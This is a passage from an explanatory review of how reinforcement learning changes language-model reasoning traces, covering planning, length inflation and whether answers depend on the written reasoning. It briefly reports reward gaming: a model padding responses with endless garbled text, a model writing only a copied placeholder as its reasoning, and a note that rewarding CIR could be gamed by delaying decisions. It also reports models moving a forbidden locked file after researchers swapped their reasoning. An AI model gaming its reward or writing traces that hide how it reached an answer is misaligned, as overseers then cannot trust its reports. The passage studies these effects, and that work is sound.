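Variety in the phrases is even weaker evidence of planning. Wang and colleagues measure it by entropy, which is highest when a model uses many phrases equally often. A model that picked at random among four ways of saying "let's try something else" would score log 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four phrases, without planning anything. Longer traces can also contain more kinds of phrase. The phrase "we can use the fact that" introduces a deduction, which may not be part of a plan.

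The team's training experiment is more informative. They modified GRPO to favor strategic phrases. Each token's advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and tokens in strategic phrases get an extra 20% of the advantage's absolute value. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the advantage of such a token rises from 0.75 to 0.90 in the successes and from −0.25 to −0.20 in the failures. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B improved on four of six benchmarks and got worse on the other two.

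This method reinforces strategic phrases whether or not they help. For a phrase that appears once in every rollout, ordinary advantages sum to zero, but the modified ones sum to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = 0.6. A rise in the frequency of such phrases is therefore not evidence that they are useful. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but the experiment needs a control that gives the same boost to other common phrases.

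Counts also depend heavily on definitions. Bogdan and colleagues classified 15.5% of sentences as planning. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label the steps in a 15-billion-parameter model's AIME traces, and only 0.5% of steps set a subgoal before RLVR and 1.4% afterward. The direction of change also varies, since reward had suppressed subgoal setting in Llama on Countdown.

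### Plans that are never written

A model can also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, completes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it wrote the first word of that line. When the team suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" as the planned word, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

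Changing the target changed the work leading to it, which meets the most telling condition for a functional subgoal. Planning therefore doesn't require a reasoning trace or training on long reasoning. The result leaves open whether pretraining alone is enough, because Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its chat models. The plan also covered only one line of verse, and having two candidate endings doesn't establish that the model compared them.

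A reasoning model might likewise settle on making 8 before it writes line 5, which would then only report the plan.

### Replacing a written plan

The closest experiments on written plans replace much more than one subgoal. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked two Qwen models to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave each model the reasoning it had written for the other version. When the file was locked and the models kept the reasoning they had written for that version, neither ever moved it. When they were given their reasoning from the unlocked version instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as they moved the file when it was unlocked.

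Changing only the statements about the lock altered the move in just one case. The models therefore seem to have followed the trace's plan or conclusion rather than its statements about the lock. But if the borrowed reasoning ended by naming the command, the models could have copied that command. When the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

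*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a different result for DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model that writes reasoning before it moves. The stated choice of action is the part of the reasoning that most directly specifies whether the gripper should close on its target, but reversing it affected the robot's movements less than replacing all the reasoning with gibberish did. The robot succeeded 91% of the time with no reasoning, so it had little need for a written plan.

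Few experiments seem to replace one stated subgoal, leave the rest of the trace alone, and measure whether the next steps pursue the new target. Countdown would suit such a test. An experimenter could change lines 4 and 5 to the tempting but unworkable plan of making 28 and then adding 4. If the stated subgoal guides the next steps, the model should try to make 28, give up when that fails, and look for another way to reach 32. A model that kept trying to make 28 would be following the subgoal but no longer working toward 32.

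## What longer deliberation adds

Plans, checks and changes of approach take tokens, and models usually write longer responses as reinforcement learning goes on. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer while its scores rose, which suggests that it was learning to reason more about each problem. Harder problems often need more steps, but responses can also grow longer because of a quirk in the training formula, or because a correct answer earns the same reward after 3,000 tokens as after 300.

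### A penalty that thins with length

When GRPO updates the model, it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this favors long wrong answers. The push on each token is

push per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the response

If two of eight rollouts succeed, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, which gives these pushes per token:

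| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Suppose a model has already gone wrong and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or carry on to 1,000. As with the two Countdown strategies, the push on the logit for carrying on is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two pushes:

0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.00058 + 0.0058) = +0.0013

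Training discourages both choices, but it discourages stopping ten times as much, so continuing becomes more likely. Without the division by length, both choices would get −0.58 and neither would become more likely. For right answers the sign reverses, and the model learns to write shorter responses.

These effects partly offset each other, since the six wrong rollouts carry the same total weight as the two right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) so considers the bias not very significant in GRPO, though larger in the related algorithm GSPO. We therefore expect wrong answers to grow more than right ones. In a small check on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212.

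Liu and colleagues corrected the formula by dividing by a constant instead of the response's length. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to problems that nearly all or hardly any rollouts solve. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Responses grew longer as reward rose in both runs, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. The corrected version restrained this growth and made wrong answers on test problems much shorter, without hurting accuracy. Because the team changed two things at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the derivation does predict shorter wrong answers. They also found the division by length in five popular PPO implementations, so switching algorithms doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

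A larger experiment, on a 104-billion-parameter model, had the opposite result. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that response length stayed flat with the formula that divides by length and grew with the one that doesn't. They explain that without the division, a long response carries more total credit. That explanation is incomplete, because a long wrong response then carries more total blame too. They also used a different update rule from Liu's team. Evidently, the formula alone isn't enough to predict how length will change over a whole training run.

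### Text that costs nothing

Problems that a model always solves are a good place to look for unnecessary text, because they provide no training signal and so no reason to write more. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model's responses grew longer even on problems it had always solved from the start of training. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, but increased more on hard ones. They attribute this to the model using the same weights for both, so habits that help on hard problems carry over to easy ones.

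Tang and colleagues also found that responses kept getting longer on easy problems the model could already solve. When they raised the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the average response nearly doubled in length but the reward barely improved. In another run, the format reward didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and the model learned to add endless garbled text. Requiring a proper ending solved this.

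To discourage excess length, when all 32 rollouts in a group were right, Wu's team cut off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. If the cut removes one response's answer, that response's reward falls to 0 and its advantage becomes −5.6, while the other 31 each get +0.18. The rule affected about 0.5% of responses. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with average tokens in brackets, for three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

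| Model size | Before training | Trained with an 8,000-token limit | Trained with a 4,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% (15,498) | 52.2% (5,151) | 43.1% (3,342) |
| 7 billion | 55.1% (13,088) | 62.6% (4,903) | 54.8% (2,958) |
| 32 billion | 72.4% (10,299) | 73.2% (4,151) | 65.3% (2,622) |

The cutting rule, ordinary reinforcement learning and the length limits all contributed to these changes. Still, the largest model used about 60% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Its accuracy then fell by almost eight points under the tighter limit, so a large part of the remaining text was useful. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which rescales rewards by relative length, similarly reports using over 40% fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of performance.

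### When length buys accuracy

On hard problems, longer traces can go with large gains. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and tested successive checkpoints on 456 difficult problems. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the average number of tokens:

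accuracy ≈ a + b × log(average tokens)

Each doubling of length therefore came with about the same gain, so the gain from 35,000 to 70,000 tokens was about as large as the gain from 17,500 to 35,000. The team calls this a regularity of its own setup, not a universal law. The pattern doesn't show that length caused the gains, because later checkpoints had more training as well as longer traces.

Two runs with responses of similar length reached different accuracy. In one, with a limit of 90,000 tokens, the model leveled off at about 33% when its responses averaged around 70,000 tokens. The other first trained the model to judge whether proposed programs were correct, and reached about 38% with a similar number of tokens. The model presumably gained the extra five points by using its tokens better, perhaps because it had become better at evaluating its own attempts.

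Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model to work in three modes, each with its own prompt and length limit, which allows a comparison of the modes within one set of weights.

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3% | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9% | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2% | 91.4% | 78.4% |

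The first increase in length added 22 points on AIME 2026, and the second added less than one. On HMMT, which is harder for this model, the second increase added four points. Some of the low mode's errors may be responses cut off at its 4,000-token limit, but that would also mean the model needed more tokens for those problems.

Longer reasoning can also make single answers worse. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained copies of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, for example, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

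Yet each model's most common answer kept getting more accurate as traces grew longer. Suppose that with short traces, a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and a second on 30%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second on 60%. With longer traces, it solves them on 60% and 50% of attempts, and its wrong answers vary. Its average accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but its most common answer is now right on both problems instead of one. Longer deliberation can thus make a model's most common answer more accurate while giving each attempt more chances to go wrong.

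*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a similar peak for R1 on several individual AIME problems. In multiplication, however, the length of R1's reasoning hardly mattered. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve.

The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue that the maze models' trace lengths depended on how closely a maze resembled the training data, not on how much search it needed. The lengths matched those of A* only on familiar kinds of maze. These models learned by imitation, and training with rewards might have taught them to match length to difficulty. However, the reward-trained models in the previous experiments still wrote more about problems they could already solve.

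### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Even a model that has improved a great deal might not need a long trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how late in the trace the model settles on its answer. The team cuts the trace after each token, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability of its original answer. They then compare this with its probability after the whole trace:

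CIR = average over all cuts of JS(probability after the cut, probability after the whole trace)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.05 for the first 60 tokens of a 100-token trace and 0.95 after that. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.49 at each of the first 60 cuts and zero at the rest, so CIR is about 0.30. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, CIR is zero.

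A model could score well even if the words themselves didn't matter. One that computed its answer gradually over a row of dots would do so, since cutting the dots short would interrupt the computation.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader can get the answer from the trace. The team deletes the answer wherever it appears, then asks GPT-4o-mini to work out the model's answer from the trace, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The Countdown trace would probably pass, because "30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8" and the plan to multiply by 4 are enough to rebuild the solution. A trace containing only "Try combinations until one works" would fail. A trace can pass with steps missing, but it can fail if it uses numbers from the question without repeating them.

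The team trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of generated puzzle, using GRPO and traces of up to 1,024 tokens. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had largely settled on its answer to those before writing any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with them, as one would expect if reward mostly strengthens what a model already does.

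The traces also changed during training. On geometry problems, the model began writing out slopes and equations. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy rose while its traces shrank to vague plans. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase it had copied from the prompt's format description.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, models trained to write traces scored on average 5.3 points lower than models trained without them. On the other tasks, the models trained to write traces scored 18 points higher. This is strong evidence that the traces that scored low on both measures weren't responsible for the gains in accuracy. It also supports the measures, which separated the tasks where traces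 helped from those where they didn't.

Adding CIR or SR to the reward restored both measures, because raising one generally raised the other. Accuracy stayed about the same. SR also rose in a stricter version that removed any restatement of the question from the trace, so the model hadn't simply learned to repeat the question. However, rewarding CIR means rewarding the model for being unable to answer early, so a model might raise its score by delaying a decision it could have made at once.

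### From reasoning tokens to answers

Other experiments follow information from the reasoning to the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three small models distilled from R1. When the researchers made these models skip the reasoning by inserting a statement that they had finished thinking, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 10 points. For the full R1, it fell by about 5 points.

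As the model wrote its final solution, the attention of some heads in the middle layers moved through the reasoning trace from beginning to end, often stopping near words such as "wait". This suggests that the model uses the trace, but it may do so to write up a solution rather than to choose an answer.

The team tested for a direct effect with pairs of simple questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They copied the activations at the token that stated the answer from one trace into the other. In their main example, this moved the model up to about halfway from one answer to the other, so information can flow from a single reasoning token to the answer. But because that token already stated the answer, the result shows that the model can copy a conclusion, not that it used the steps leading up to it.

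In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested whether each step a model writes depends on the one before it. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in stages, for example 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644 and 644 + 3 = 647. When they changed a digit in one step, the next result changed to match 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

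The researchers found that their edits changed how the model worked, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the model could often produce the answer without its written steps. They focused on the second addition, where the result followed the changed digit only 21.1% of the time. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from undisturbed runs on other problems, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other disturbed runs, it was 14.7%, so replacing the patterns didn't by itself produce the increase.

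The model apparently detects wrong numbers and relies on them less than it would on correct ones in the same place. Experiments that edit a trace can therefore understate how much the model normally depends on the trace. When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of 60 cases and carried it through to the answer in only 3%. These corrections could come from real checking, or the model could already have had the right sum and detected that the trace didn't lead to it.

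### Difficulty explains much of the disagreement

A trace can improve accuracy only on problems that the model can't reliably solve without it. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones when it answers immediately, and 95% and 60% when it uses a trace. The trace then adds 14 percentage points on a test where 80% of the problems are easy, and 41 points on a test where 20% are easy. Two teams studying the same model could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the trace is essential or mostly unnecessary.

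The results broadly fit this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B can do three-digit addition without writing out steps, and the steps it did write had mixed effects. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. R1 likewise committed to its answers early when questions mostly required recall, but not when they covered graduate-level science.

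Difficulty also depends on the model. On MATH-500, skipping the trace lowered accuracy about half as much for the full R1 as for the small distilled models, presumably because R1 could solve more of the problems directly. Training can also make a task easier. Once a model no longer needs to write a step down, CIR may fall even as accuracy rises.

But some traces go unused on tasks where reasoning would help. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before applying reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Without these examples, CIR ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and with larger sets accuracy reached 50% to 63%. The examples may have taught the model new methods as well as training it to use its trace. Either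 way, reasoning could help on these tasks, and the model's traces had gone unused because it hadn't yet learned to write useful ones.
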